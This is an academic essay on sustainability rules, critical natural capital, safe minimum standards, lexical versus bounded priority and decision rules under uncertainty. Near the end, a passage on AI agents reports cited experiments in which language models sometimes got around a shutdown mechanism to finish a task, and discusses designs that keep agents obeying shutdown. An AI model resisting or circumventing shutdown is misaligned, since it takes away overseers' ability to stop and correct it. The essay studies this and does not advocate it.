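DesRoches's final definition is less convincing than the formula. To fit the planetary boundaries, he counts a condition as basic if pushing it past a critical threshold creates a "non-trivial" chance that some members of the group will die. Ordinary air pollution kills some members of any large population, so the air over almost every city might qualify. That is a good reason to clean the air, but it hardly makes city smog comparable to the loss of the ozone layer. A definition meant to justify exceptional protection needs a threshold for both the number of deaths and their likelihood.

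DesRoches also examines other arguments that nature has no substitute, and finds most of them weak. One is that people make machines out of natural materials. This means they cannot do without nature altogether, but they might manage with far less of it. The economist Herman Daly argued that materials and the tools that shape them are complements, since a sculptor, for example, needs both bronze and a chisel. DesRoches replies that better designs can overcome shortages, and that technology often reduces the raw material that production needs. A further argument is that nobody would have bothered to accumulate machines if nature could already do their work. DesRoches answers with a point from the economist Wilfred Beckerman, that the same thing can be a substitute in one setting and a complement in another.

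The evidence that technology saves materials concerns nature as a source of things like metal and timber. It has much less bearing on the climate or the ozone layer, which nobody has ever replaced. Even for ordinary resources, past experience can mislead. Economists measure how easily producers can swap one input for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, output Y depends on natural capital N and made capital K:

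Y = [½N^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, enough made capital can replace nature entirely, but if it is below 1, output falls to zero as nature runs out. Suppose N and K both start at 100, so output is also 100. The table shows how much made capital the economy needs to keep output at 100 as nature declines.

| Natural capital left | Made capital needed if σ = 2 | Made capital needed if σ = 0.5 |
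|---|---|---|
| 90 | 111 | 113 |
| 80 | 122 | 133 |
| 60 | 150 | 300 |
| 50 | 167 | No amount is enough |

When a tenth of the natural capital is gone, the two economies look almost the same, and an economist with imperfect data could easily confuse them. When half is gone, one economy needs two-thirds more made capital, and the other cannot recover however much made capital it adds. An estimate of σ from a period of mild depletion is therefore weak evidence about severe depletion. Ekins and colleagues cite a similar warning from the economists Kerry Smith and John Krutilla, who thought the substitutions in an abstract production function might violate physical laws.

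### Why single out nature at all?

Holland raises a deeper objection in his response to *Blueprint for a Green Economy*, a 1989 book by Pearce, Anil Markandya and Edward Barbier that defined sustainable development in terms of human welfare and then gave natural capital special protection. He asks why an irreversible loss should matter to a theory about well-being if total capital is maintained. If the loss does lower well-being, the rule to maintain total capital already forbids it.

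Holland also doubts that irreplaceable things and natural things are the same. A medieval cathedral is irreplaceable but built by people, and some natural substances have good artificial substitutes. The smallpox virus is both natural and irreplaceable, yet almost nobody counts it as capital. Holland concludes that the *Blueprint* values nature for reasons that its theory leaves out. He would rather defend nature openly as a particular historical thing, which gene banks could not preserve even if they kept all its genetic information. This resembles Sunstein's idea that extinction matters because each species is unique.

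DesRoches thinks strong sustainability is probably true, since people almost certainly need some natural conditions that nothing else can supply. But he argues that this makes no difference to policy, because supporters of weak sustainability would never deplete something that everyone's welfare depends on.

Both arguments work well if people know which assets are critical, but they often don't, and that is the case for a separate constraint. Suppose σ is 0.5 in an economy whose analysts believe it is 2. They approve a plan that halves natural capital and raises made capital to 167, and they calculate that nobody will be worse off. Output actually falls to 77. A minimum level for natural capital would have prevented the mistake, although it would have been redundant if the analysts had been right. Ekins and colleagues make a similar point about method. Analysts who keep separate records for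 natural capital may discover that some of it is replaceable, but if they start by adding everything up in money, they can never find out whether the sum made sense.

A drawback of this defence is that a constraint that protects people from their own errors will sometimes protect things they could have done without. Holland is also right that the defence gives no reason to protect all of nature and nothing else. It covers whatever might be essential and would be hard to replace, which could include a seed bank or the knowledge of how to run a water system.

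### Strict or bounded?

Writers on critical natural capital often seem to want strict lexical priority. Ekins and colleagues propose, among other principles, that "critical ecosystems and ecological features must be absolutely protected" and that people should forgo technologies that threaten serious and long-lasting damage, whatever the level of risk. DesRoches reads the first principle as in effect giving critical natural capital infinite value. He rejects infinite value in its simple form, but his alternative still ranks preserving such capital infinitely far above ordinary gains.

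That reading of Ekins and his colleagues is too strong. At the end of the same article, they call the priority of environmental sustainability a "fundamentally political choice" and say they can easily imagine governments trading sustainability off against other aims. They want their method to make such a trade-off visible, so that people can debate it for what it is. The method measures how far a government is from the standard and what closing the gap would cost, but it does not settle how much cost is too much, the question Bishop's proviso raises.

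Cost can also influence the threshold before anyone applies the rule. Özkaynak and colleagues quote the ecological economists Jean-François Noël and Martin O'Connor, who expect thresholds for critical natural capital to be scientifically plausible and socially acceptable, and describe them as the product of negotiation. Suppose biologists recommend a limit of 50 tonnes of phosphorus for the lake, farmers protest, and the parties settle on 65. The rule may then look absolute, but the farmers' costs have already weakened it. An explicit cost ceiling would have kept the biologists' figure on record and shown how much protection the community gave up to save money.

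The nitrogen boundary shows why a government might want to limit the sacrifices it makes to protect natural capital. In 2009 people were taking about 121 million tonnes of nitrogen a year out of the air, and the proposed boundary was 35 million. Meeting it at once would have meant cutting a flow that farmers rely on for fertiliser by about 71 percent. A government that gave the boundary strict priority would have to make that cut even if harvests collapsed. A more reasonable government would reduce the flow as fast as it could without causing hunger, so it would not be treating the boundary as an absolute rule.

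On one view, the safe minimum standard lies between weak and strong sustainability. Like strong sustainability, it protects a particular asset and does not allow other forms of capital to compensate for its loss, but it permits exceptions when protection costs too much, which a strict version of strong sustainability does not. Suppose the region with the groundwater basin sets a cost ceiling of $5 million a year. If the factory plan would earn $3 million a year more than the best plan that spares the basin, the region keeps the basin, even if analysts think it is worth only $2 million. If the factory plan would earn $8 million more, the region may weigh the basin against the factory, as it would under weak sustainability.

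Pearce took a similar position. In the passage that Özkaynak and colleagues quote, he interprets the standard as a presumption against harming the environment unless the cost of avoiding harm is, in some sense, very high. He adds that any such rule implies an economic value for what it protects, which Özkaynak and colleagues take as a sign that monetary valuation has returned. Pearce is right in a limited sense, since a region that would pay up to $5 million to keep its basin has revealed something about how much it values the basin. But it could still apply the rule without first pricing the basin.

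How much an escape clause matters depends on how broadly people define "critical". If the term covers landscapes that a community loves, or every process with a planetary boundary, protection will sometimes require a greater sacrifice than anyone should make, and a rule without an escape clause will either do harm or be ignored. If it covers only what humanity needs to survive, an escape clause seems almost pointless, because hardly any sacrifice could be worse than the loss. Even then, governments usually choose between slightly different chances of disaster rather than between certain survival and certain extinction, and it is far less obvious that people should give up everything else for a very small improvement in those chances.

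## How does a bounded rule differ from strict lexical priority?

Strict lexical priority and a bounded lexical rule can lead a government to very different decisions when its options carry slightly different chances of disaster. Either rule can also lead to a different decision than cost-benefit analysis would.

### Three rules for one choice

Suppose the government must choose one project from a list. Each project a has a probability p(a) of causing a catastrophe and an ordinary value v(a), which covers everything except the catastrophe. The catastrophe would cause a loss of L, in the same units as v.

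A government that maximises expected value, as in cost-benefit analysis, chooses the project with the highest

v(a) − p(a) × L

A government that follows strict lexical priority chooses the project with the lowest p(a). It looks at v(a) only if several projects tie for the lowest probability.

A government that follows a bounded lexical rule fixes two numbers in advance. One is the standard, s, which is the highest probability of catastrophe it will normally accept. The other is the cost ceiling, K, which does the same job as C in the account of Bishop's proviso. The government then compares the most valuable project on the whole list with the most valuable project that meets the standard:

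sacrifice = (highest v on the list) − (highest v among projects with p ≤ s)

If the sacrifice is no more than K, the government chooses the best project that meets the standard. If the sacrifice is larger, or if no project meets the standard, the government reopens the decision and may weigh the catastrophe against everything else.

Writing the standard as a probability makes the three rules comparable, but officials would rarely apply it that way because they can check an erosion limit or a farming practice without estimating p.

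Suppose a risky project is worth 100, a safe project is worth 60, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, the standard is 0.1% and the cost ceiling is 50. Assume for now that the safe project carries no risk of catastrophe.

| Value of the risky project | Its probability of catastrophe | Choice under expected value | Choice under strict priority | Choice under the bounded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
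| 100 | 0.05% | Risky | Safe | Risky |
| 100 | 0.2% | Risky | Safe | Safe |
| 100 | 1% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 120 | 0.2% | Risky | Safe | Reopen |
| 120 | 1% | Safe | Safe | Reopen |

Under expected value, the government switches to the safe project once the probability passes 0.4%, because at that point the expected loss (10,000 × 0.004) equals the 40 units it would give up. Under the bounded rule, the exact probability doesn't matter once it exceeds the standard. The sacrifice of 40 is below the limit of 50, so the government chooses the safe project whether the risk is 0.2% or 20%.

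If the risky project is worth 120, the sacrifice rises to 60 and the safe project loses its priority. The government can still choose the safe project. If it goes back to expected value, for instance, it will do so whenever the risk is above 0.6%.

If the government always goes back to expected value when it reopens a decision, the bounded rule makes it more cautious than expected value would only when the risk is between 0.1% and 0.5%. Above 0.5%, the expected loss is more than 50, so a government maximising expected value would accept any sacrifice the ceiling allows.

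Below 0.1%, the bounded rule can make the government less cautious than expected value would. If the risky project is worth 65 and has a 0.09% chance of catastrophe, the government takes it because it meets the standard, even though the expected loss is 9 and the extra value is 5. Barrington (2022) makes a similar complaint in *Deontological decision theory* about rules that ignore small probabilities, since people who follow them don't respond to differences below the threshold. The government could avoid this problem by using expected value to choose among the projects that meet the standard.

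All of these comparisons assume that someone knows p and L. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody does, and the 0.5% figure can't be calculated.

### Why strict priority never reaches its second aim

Strict priority, which looks merely cautious in the table, becomes extreme when the safe project also carries a small risk. Suppose the safe project has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the government can also choose a token project that is worth 1 and has a 0.99-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Under strict priority, the government must choose the token project. It gives up 59 units of value to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in 100 million, which lowers the expected loss in this example by 0.0001.

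Under strict lexical priority, ordinary value only breaks ties, and ties are rare. In alphabetical order, later letters matter because there are only 26 letters, so many words share the first one. If the first letter could be any number between 0 and 1, almost no two words would share it, and the second would almost never matter. Similarly, when every option carries some catastrophic risk, the probabilities will almost always differ slightly, so the government will almost never compare the options' effects on schools, hospitals or wages.

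The three rules also differ in how much they spend on safety. Suppose the government has 100 units to spend, the probability of catastrophe starts at 1%, and every 10 units spent on safety cut it in half. Under expected value, the government stops at about 28 units, because beyond that point another unit would reduce the expected loss by less than one unit. Under the bounded rule, it spends about 33 units, which is enough to reach the 0.1% standard and well below the ceiling of 50. Under strict priority, it spends all 100, although the last 10 units only reduce the probability from about 0.002% to 0.001%.

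*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) gives an example from charity. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if a donor pays for training. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all charitable money should go to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

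Giving the catastrophe an infinite negative value doesn't help. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but one has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another a 1% chance, and the third a minute chance. If the patient's death has infinite negative value, multiplying that value by any positive probability leaves it infinite, so all three drugs come out equally bad and the doctor may give any of them.

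Smith avoids this by scoring outcomes on two separate scales, a framework known as lexicographic expected utility. A death is (−1, 0), a headache is (0, −1), and the doctor compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. The three drugs now have different scores on the first scale (−0.2, −0.01 and a number very close to zero), so the doctor must give the safest. But this framework has the same fault as the token project. A short drive to buy painkillers carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident, so under this rule no number of headaches could justify it.

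### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Philosophers have argued about this problem mainly over absolute moral prohibitions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save the ten, and nobody knows for certain whether the skier means to cause the avalanche. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person must decide how likely it has to be that the skier is innocent before the prohibition applies.

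Huemer considers three answers and rejects them all. If any chance of innocence is enough to trigger the prohibition, courts could never punish anyone. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies, because people are almost never certain. The remaining answer is a threshold probability, t, above which the act is forbidden whatever good it would do. Huemer objects that two acts can each carry a risk just below t and be permissible whether or not the other takes place, yet doing both is forbidden because the combined risk is above t.

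Defenders of a threshold might apply it to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer replies that a court system would then break the rule even if it convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold t, because over millions of trials it would still almost certainly punish an innocent person. Applying the threshold to each juror's own record would also be odd, because a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need 99% confidence in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%.

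Another defence limits the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Huemer answers with the case of a soldier who can end a war by shooting one man or by destroying a city of a million civilians. There is a 10.1% chance that the man is a non-combatant. A computer will choose the city at random from ten, so each civilian in those cities faces a 10% risk. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city. A catastrophe standard based on individual risk could fail badly in the same way, because a danger spread over many people can be enormous while each person's share looks acceptable.

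Some absolutists try to limit the prohibition to things people can be sure about, such as their own intentions. Huemer doubts that this works for any widely held theory, because a person who is sure of intending harm may still be unsure whether the victim is innocent. He prefers to give every moral reason a finite weight. If a wrong has weight W when it is certain, a probability p of doing it has weight p × W, just as a catastrophe is weighted by its probability in an expected value calculation.

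In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that a prohibition based on a fixed level of risk, regardless of the alternatives, can't meet a set of modest conditions. One is that redescribing the same acts as a single plan should not change whether they are permissible. Another is that when someone has to choose between two equally beneficial acts, only the less wrongful one is permissible. A fixed threshold fails this condition when both acts exceed it, because it forbids them equally.

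One kind of absolutist rule is lexicographic, like Smith's two scales. It always permits something, since even in a bad situation some act is the least wrongful. This improves on forbidding everything, but as Lee-Stronach acknowledges, the slightest chance of doing right still outweighs any amount of certain good.

The other rule limits how much ordinary benefits can add up to when they compete with a wrong. Suppose all possible ordinary benefits together count for at most 1,000, while a catastrophe counts for 10,000. No benefit could then justify a probability of catastrophe above 10%, but a large benefit could justify a much smaller probability. Under Bishop's rule, by contrast, a large enough sacrifice reopens the decision however likely the catastrophe is. Lee-Stronach concedes that the limit needs a justification, because it is unclear why helping one person should count for less when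 others benefit too.

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) develops another approach, which is to ignore risks that are small enough. Smith shows that it is hard to stop the results from depending on how outcomes are divided. Suppose people may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 5 million, and someone takes a pill at random from a pile of 10 million. If one pill is poisoned, the risk of death is below the threshold, but if ten are poisoned, it is one in a million, which is above it. The person could still list the ten poisoned pills as separate outcomes, each with a probability of one in 10 million, and ignore them all. If they also listed every harmless pill separately, they would have to ignore every possible outcome.

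Smith judges whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal it is, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive in a sound car with a sober driver would need explaining, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some would not, however finely someone divides up the pile. This test removes the trick with the list, but it looks hard to apply to a new kind of danger, because nobody has seen enough of it to know what is normal.

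### What goes wrong at the cost ceiling

A bounded rule avoids the extremes of strict priority, but the ceiling creates other problems, most obviously that a small change in value can reverse the decision at K. If the risky project in the example has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and is worth 110, the sacrifice is exactly 50 and the government keeps the safe project. If it is worth 111, the sacrifice exceeds K, so the government reopens the decision and, under expected value, chooses the risky project. Developers whose projects fall just short of the ceiling therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate their projects' value.

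An option nobody would choose can also change the decision. In the earlier example, the projects are worth 100 and 60, and the first carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. Choosing the safe project sacrifices 40, so the government accepts it. Now suppose someone proposes a reckless project worth 120, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. The sacrifice is now measured against 120 and rises to 60, which is enough to reopen the decision. The government then rejects the reckless project and chooses the one worth 100, because it has the highest expected value. Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A government could prevent it by measuring the sacrifice only against projects it would seriously consider if the standard didn't exist.

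The result also depends on how officials group decisions. Suppose two standards, one for a river and one for a forest, each require a sacrifice of 30. If officials consider them separately, each sacrifice is below the ceiling of 50, and both places keep their protection. If officials consider them together, the total of 60 exceeds the ceiling and they reopen both decisions, even though nothing about the river or the forest has changed. This formalizes the objection that a critic raised to Bishop's condor study.

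Whether a project meets the standard also depends on how risks are grouped, which is Huemer's point about the threshold t. Two projects that each carry a 0.06% chance of catastrophe meet a 0.1% standard separately, but their combined risk of about 0.12% exceeds it. A developer would therefore prefer that officials assess risks one project at a time and add up all the costs of protection, while a conservationist would prefer the opposite.

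The natural remedy is to set both limits for a defined group of decisions, such as everything a ministry approves in a year. Huemer's example of the jurors shows the drawback. What officials may approve will depend on what they approved earlier in the year, so they may approve one project and reject an identical one. That seems unfair in a criminal trial, where each defendant is entitled to the same standard of proof. It is less troubling with public spending, where governments already turn down projects because the money has run out. But somebody still has to define the group, and a government that does so after seeing the projects can pick the definition that gives the result it wants.

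### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Moral philosophers have long debated a bounded rule called threshold deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because of the kind of acts they are, even when they would have the best results. In threshold deontology, a prohibition on such an act holds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of torturing an innocent person. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, torturing one person is wrong if it would save two others but permissible if it would save a thousand. The threshold can be the same for every prohibition or higher for worse acts.

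In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Alexander criticised the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his objections is that when the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to put another person in danger so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes justified. A cost ceiling can be exploited in the same way, because a developer whose project is slightly too small to trigger the escape clause can enlarge the project.

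Alexander's more basic charge is that thresholds are ad hoc. If the threshold for torture is a thousand lives, why isn't it 900 or 2,000? The philosopher Anthony Ellis develops this objection in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder, and varies the number of hostages from one to 400. Most people who accept a threshold think the murder is wrong with one hostage and permissible with 400, so it must become permissible somewhere in between. Ellis argues that they can't explain where, because the murder is supposed to be wrong regardless of its consequences, which leaves no common scale for comparing it with a number of deaths.

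Ellis rejects two popular replies. Some philosophers say that a wise person would judge each case, but Ellis answers that this person would need considerations to base the judgement on, and nobody has said what they are. Others say that the boundary is vague, like the one between being bald and having hair. Ellis answers that a vague boundary still has to be somewhere, and that saying the murder becomes permissible at roughly 50 to 60 hostages is just as arbitrary as saying it becomes permissible at 57.

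In an Arizona State University thesis, Cook defends the threshold view, partly with Moore's analogy of a dam. Water builds up behind the dam but does no damage until it spills over the top. Similarly, bad consequences always count towards the threshold, but ignoring them is not wrong until they reach it. Cook adds that breaking the prohibition remains wrong to some degree even beyond the threshold, so someone who breaks it might reasonably feel regret or owe reparations. This explains how a threshold works better than it explains where it should be. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies to Alexander that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on how we understand a more basic issue in deontology.

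Ellis himself gives the most useful reply for public policy, which is that legislators often choose arbitrary numbers and see nothing wrong with it. A speed limit, for example, is meant roughly to protect people from death and injury, and that aim determines which limits would be sensible and which absurd. Legislators then pick a number within the sensible range. Ellis calls this an arbitrary point within a non-arbitrary range, and he thinks we should do the same in morality.

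A cost ceiling fits this model fairly well, because it is a number that people adopt for a purpose. It would protect nothing if it were so low that every developer exceeded it, and it would defeat its purpose if it were so high that people went hungry. The economists Bishop and Scott recall Bishop's observation that the smaller the cost of saving a species, the more likely the benefits are to exceed it, even if nobody can measure those benefits. This supports protecting species when the cost is low and hesitating when it is high, but it doesn't identify a particular figure for the ceiling.

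Some of Ellis's doubts remain. Setting a speed limit involves weighing some risks to life against others, whereas setting a cost ceiling involves weighing money against a loss that no one can price. The range of sensible cost ceilings will therefore be much wider, and more open to dispute, than that of sensible speed limits.

Someone might try to avoid arbitrariness by letting the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong. According to the encyclopedia, threshold deontology may then be equivalent to a form of consequentialism, the view that only results matter. The same thing happens to a bounded rule. If the ceiling always equals p × L, the jump disappears, but above the standard the rule becomes an expected-value calculation, and the government again needs a reliable p and L. A fixed ceiling is cruder, but it can be used without those numbers.

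### Priority and slack in planning algorithms

Computer scientists face a similar choice when they program a machine to pursue several goals in order of importance. In 2015 Kyle Wray and colleagues published a planning method that relaxes the strict order with a slack parameter, δ. The planner finds the best achievable result on the most important goal, keeps every plan that comes within δ of that result, and then chooses among them by the next goal. If δ is zero, the method is the same as strict lexical priority.

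In the earlier example, with a slack of 0.3 percentage points, the planner would choose the project worth 100, despite its 0.2% chance of catastrophe, over the one with no risk. With a slack of 0.1 points, the planner would have to choose the safe project. Slack therefore prevents the paralysis, because small differences in risk no longer determine every choice. It also always leaves at least one plan to choose from, whereas a fixed standard can rule out every option.

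But slack limits how much safety the planner may give up, whereas Bishop's proviso limits how much people must sacrifice for safety. With a slack of 0.1 points, the planner would reject the 0.2% risk even if the risky project were worth a million. To get a bounded lexical rule, a designer would have to add a separate test for K.

Slack also has a grouping problem, because losses allowed at each step add up. If a planner may give up an amount η at every step and discounts each later step by a factor γ, the discounted total can reach η / (1 − γ). To keep that total within an overall slack of δ, the designer has to set η = (1 − γ) × δ. If γ is 0.99, each step may use only a hundredth of the overall slack.

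Some researchers want AI agents to give strict priority to the instruction to shut down. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider how to design an agent that obeys this instruction, doesn't try to cause or prevent it, and otherwise does its work well. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

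A designer could give the agent a bonus for obeying. If the agent can gain up to 10 units per task by ignoring an instruction to shut down, a bonus of 25 is large enough when one or two tasks remain, but with three left the agent can gain more by carrying on. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus fails, as in Smith's example of the three drugs, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

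They therefore score each action on two scales, as Smith does. The first score is 1 if the agent does what the human wants (shutting down when told to, or staying on otherwise) and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the value of the agent's work, which matters only when the first scores are equal. Such utilities are non-Archimedean, meaning no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one. The researchers also advise designers to build this priority into the agent, because an agent that has to learn it from examples of human preferences may learn it wrongly.

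Strict priority works in this model because an action either complies or it doesn't, so many actions tie with a score of 1 and the agent can choose the most useful of them. Benavoli and his colleagues recognise that this is unusual. If "do not kill" came first, a robot might refuse to drive for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

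Even so, the solution depends on treating compliance as certain. Suppose the agent thinks each of its actions slightly changes the chance that it will receive or carry out a later instruction to shut down. If it ranks actions by the probability of complying, it will hardly ever find a tie. It might then spend all its time testing its off switch and never work.

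## Can decision theory justify the rule?

A fixed cost ceiling is convenient when nobody knows the probabilities, but its convenience doesn't show that it leads to good decisions. Ciriacy-Wantrup looked for a justification in game theory, which was still new when he wrote his book. Bishop and Scott quote his comparison of conservation to "man playing against nature". Bishop (1978) also started from game theory in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, then added his proviso about unacceptable costs.

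### Two games against nature

The minimax loss rule is to choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities, which made it attractive for decisions about endangered species. But in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (1991), Ready and Bishop showed that it gives opposite answers in two equally plausible games.

Suppose a development would earn 10 but wipe out a plant, and a disease would cost society 100 unless the plant cured it. In the insurance game, people know that the plant would cure the disease, but not whether the disease will come. In the lottery game, they know that the disease will come, but not whether the plant will cure it. Development income that society gives up appears in the table as a loss of 10.

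| Game | What happens | Loss from developing | Loss from preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | No disease | 0 | 10 |
| Insurance | Disease | 100 | 10 |
| Lottery | Plant is not a cure | 100 | 110 |
| Lottery | Plant is a cure | 100 | 10 |

In the insurance game, the largest loss is 100 from developing and 10 from preserving, so society should preserve the plant. In the lottery game, the largest loss is 100 from developing and 110 from preserving, so society should develop. The worst case in the lottery game is that the plant is useless, so preserving it only adds 10 to the loss from the disease. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify a safe minimum standard.

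The problem goes beyond the two games' conflicting results, because people usually face both kinds of uncertainty at once. If the disease may or may not come and the plant may or may not cure it, the worst case is a disease with no cure. The largest losses are then again 100 with development and 110 with preservation, so minimax loss recommends development. It would do so even if the development earned only 1. A rule that many economists criticised as too cautious would therefore allow almost any species to go extinct.

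Economists had criticized the standard before that. Margolis and Nævdal (2004) report in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* that Smith and Krutilla (1979), in *Endangered Species, Irreversibilities, and Uncertainty*, and later Ready and Bishop identified plausible circumstances in which giving up a species is clearly better than keeping to the standard. This is a serious objection to a standard with no limit on cost, but a weaker one to Bishop's version, which already allowed for such cases.

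### Minimising regret

In *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, Palmini (1999) tried to rescue the argument by changing the decision rule to minimising the largest regret. Regret is the loss society suffers minus the smallest loss it could have suffered in the same circumstances.

If the disease comes in the insurance game, developing costs 100 and preserving would have cost 10, so the regret from developing is 90. If no disease comes, the regret from preserving is 10. In the lottery game, the regret from developing is 90 if the plant would have been a cure, and the regret from preserving is 10 if it is useless. The largest regret in both games is 90 from developing and 10 from preserving, so society should preserve the plant to minimize its largest regret. The same is true in the game that combines the two uncertainties.

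The two games agree because they are identical except that both options cost 100 more in the lottery game when the plant makes no difference. Palmini objects that minimax loss violates bonus invariance, a condition that John Milnor proposed for rules of this kind, under which adding the same amount to every option in one set of circumstances should not change the choice. Calculating regret removes any such amount, since society would have gained or lost it whatever it did.

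Minimax regret also implies a cost ceiling. If development would earn B and the disease would cost L, the largest regret is B from preserving and L − B from developing. Society should therefore preserve the plant as long as

B < L − B, or B < L/2

If L is 100, the ceiling is 50. In Bishop's example of a possible $300 million loss, society would spend up to almost $300 million on prevention under minimax loss, but only up to $150 million under minimax regret. Palmini accepts that this argument does not make the standard absolute, since it depends on how much development society gives up. He thinks developers, rather than conservationists, still have the burden of making their case.

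Half of the possible loss is a very high ceiling if the loss is unlikely. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the ceiling is the same whether the chance of disease is one in two or one in a million.

Minimax regret also lets an option that nobody wants change the decision, a weakness the previous section found in cost ceilings generally. Suppose someone proposes a reckless project that would earn 95 if no disease came, compared with 10 for the ordinary development, but would lose 300 if it did. If no disease comes, the regret is now 95 for preserving the plant and 85 for the ordinary development. If the disease comes, the regret for the ordinary development is still 90. The largest possible regret is therefore 95 for preserving and 90 for the ordinary development, so adding the reckless project makes society switch from preserving the plant to the ordinary development.

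Seidl and Tisdell doubt that Palmini's repair settles the matter, because people can still argue about which game fits the situation and which rule to use, and because any calculation of regret depends on rough estimates of uncertain and perhaps irreversible losses. The objection about the choice of game is weaker against Palmini than against earlier writers, since his rule gives the same answer in both of these games, but the other objections stand. They add that game theorists assume everyone knows the available strategies, the possible outcomes and the payoffs, while in reality people can reasonably disagree about all of these. They conclude that logic alone can't settle such cases.

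A logging dispute in Australia shows how much depends on these choices. *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices* (Rogers and Sinden 1993) applied the insurance game to 561 hectares of old-growth forest in New South Wales that contained 18 threatened and rare species. Leaving the trees standing would reduce local sawmills' profit by $900,000 and eliminate four forestry jobs. Rogers and Sinden could not calculate the cost of losing the species, so they asked residents of two towns to compare the losses. A majority were willing to give up some regional income to ensure that endangered species survived.

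These answers supply a missing payoff, but they measure how much residents care about the species now, which may have little to do with what the species turn out to be worth. They also would not have changed the result of the lottery game, where logging is the minimax-loss choice however highly people value the species.

Direct estimates of L face a similar difficulty. Bishop and Scott discuss work by David Simpson and Amy Craft, who valued one additional species at about $33,000 as a possible source of new drugs. Simpson and Craft later found that such values depend heavily on the model, including how easily one drug can replace another. The $33,000 figure also averages over a large chance that the species proves useless. L in the games is the loss if society turns out to need the species, and that loss could be far larger.

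### When experts disagree

An analyst who has no reason to think one outcome more likely than another can still calculate expected values by treating all outcomes as equally likely, but the probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are listed. Bishop and Scott illustrate this with a dam that may make a river too cold for a fish to spawn. If the analyst lists the outcomes as extinction and survival, each gets a probability of one half. But the fish could survive either because the water stays warm enough or because sediment creates new spawning grounds downstream. If the analyst lists these separately, the probability of extinction falls to one third.

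If extinction would cost 100, the first list justifies spending up to 50 to prevent it and the second justifies only 33, although nothing about the river has changed. Minimax regret justifies spending up to 50 with either list, because listing survival twice doesn't change the largest regret.

In *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, Woodward and Bishop (1997) draw on a 1972 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. Arrow and Hurwicz showed that if people know nothing about the probabilities, and their choices meet four conditions of rationality, only the best and worst outcomes of each option should matter. Analysts usually concentrate on the middle of the range instead. Woodward and Bishop explore what the result would mean for global warming policy, using William Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy.

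Suppose one expert predicts damage of 100 and another predicts none, so the average is 50. If eight more experts predict no damage, the average falls to 10, but the extremes are still 0 and 100. Ignoring the extra forecasts makes sense if all nine optimists rely on the same untested model. If they worked independently, ignoring their forecasts discards good evidence and lets one unusual expert determine the policy.

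Someone who always chose the option with the best possible outcome could also meet Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions, and in the insurance game that person would develop. The result answers the charge that it is irrational to focus on the worst case, but it gives no reason to focus on the worst case rather than the best.

Experts often know enough to give a range of probabilities. For such cases, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people judge each option by its expected result at the least favourable probability in the range. Suppose experts put the chance of disease in the insurance game between 1% and 15%. At the midpoint of 8%, developing has an expected loss of 8, which is less than the cost of preserving the plant. At 15%, the expected loss is 15, which exceeds that cost, so a society following this rule would preserve the plant.

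Heal and Millner (2015), writing about climate change, give a reason not to rely on the midpoint. Under expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, people treat a probability pooled from conflicting models the same way as a probability from a single well-tested model. An 8% chance based on a century of medical records would then carry the same weight as an 8% chance that is the midpoint of two guesses.

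Even so, the rule doesn't always favour preservation. Suppose the chance that the plant is a cure in the lottery game also ranges from 1% to 15%. The least favourable figure for preservation is now 1%. At that figure, preservation has an expected loss of 109, compared with 100 for development, so a cautious society would choose development. Bishop and Scott take cautious rules of this kind as support for the safe minimum standard, but these rules still have the ambiguity that Ready and Bishop found.

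### Outcomes that nobody has imagined

All these rules assume that someone can list the possible outcomes. Bishop and Scott think this is unrealistic for species, and use "nescience" for situations in which people don't know all of them, let alone their probabilities. Before the discovery of penicillin, nobody listing the possible uses of mould would have included an antibiotic. When Bishop wrote about the condor in 1977, researchers had tested only about 2% of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine.

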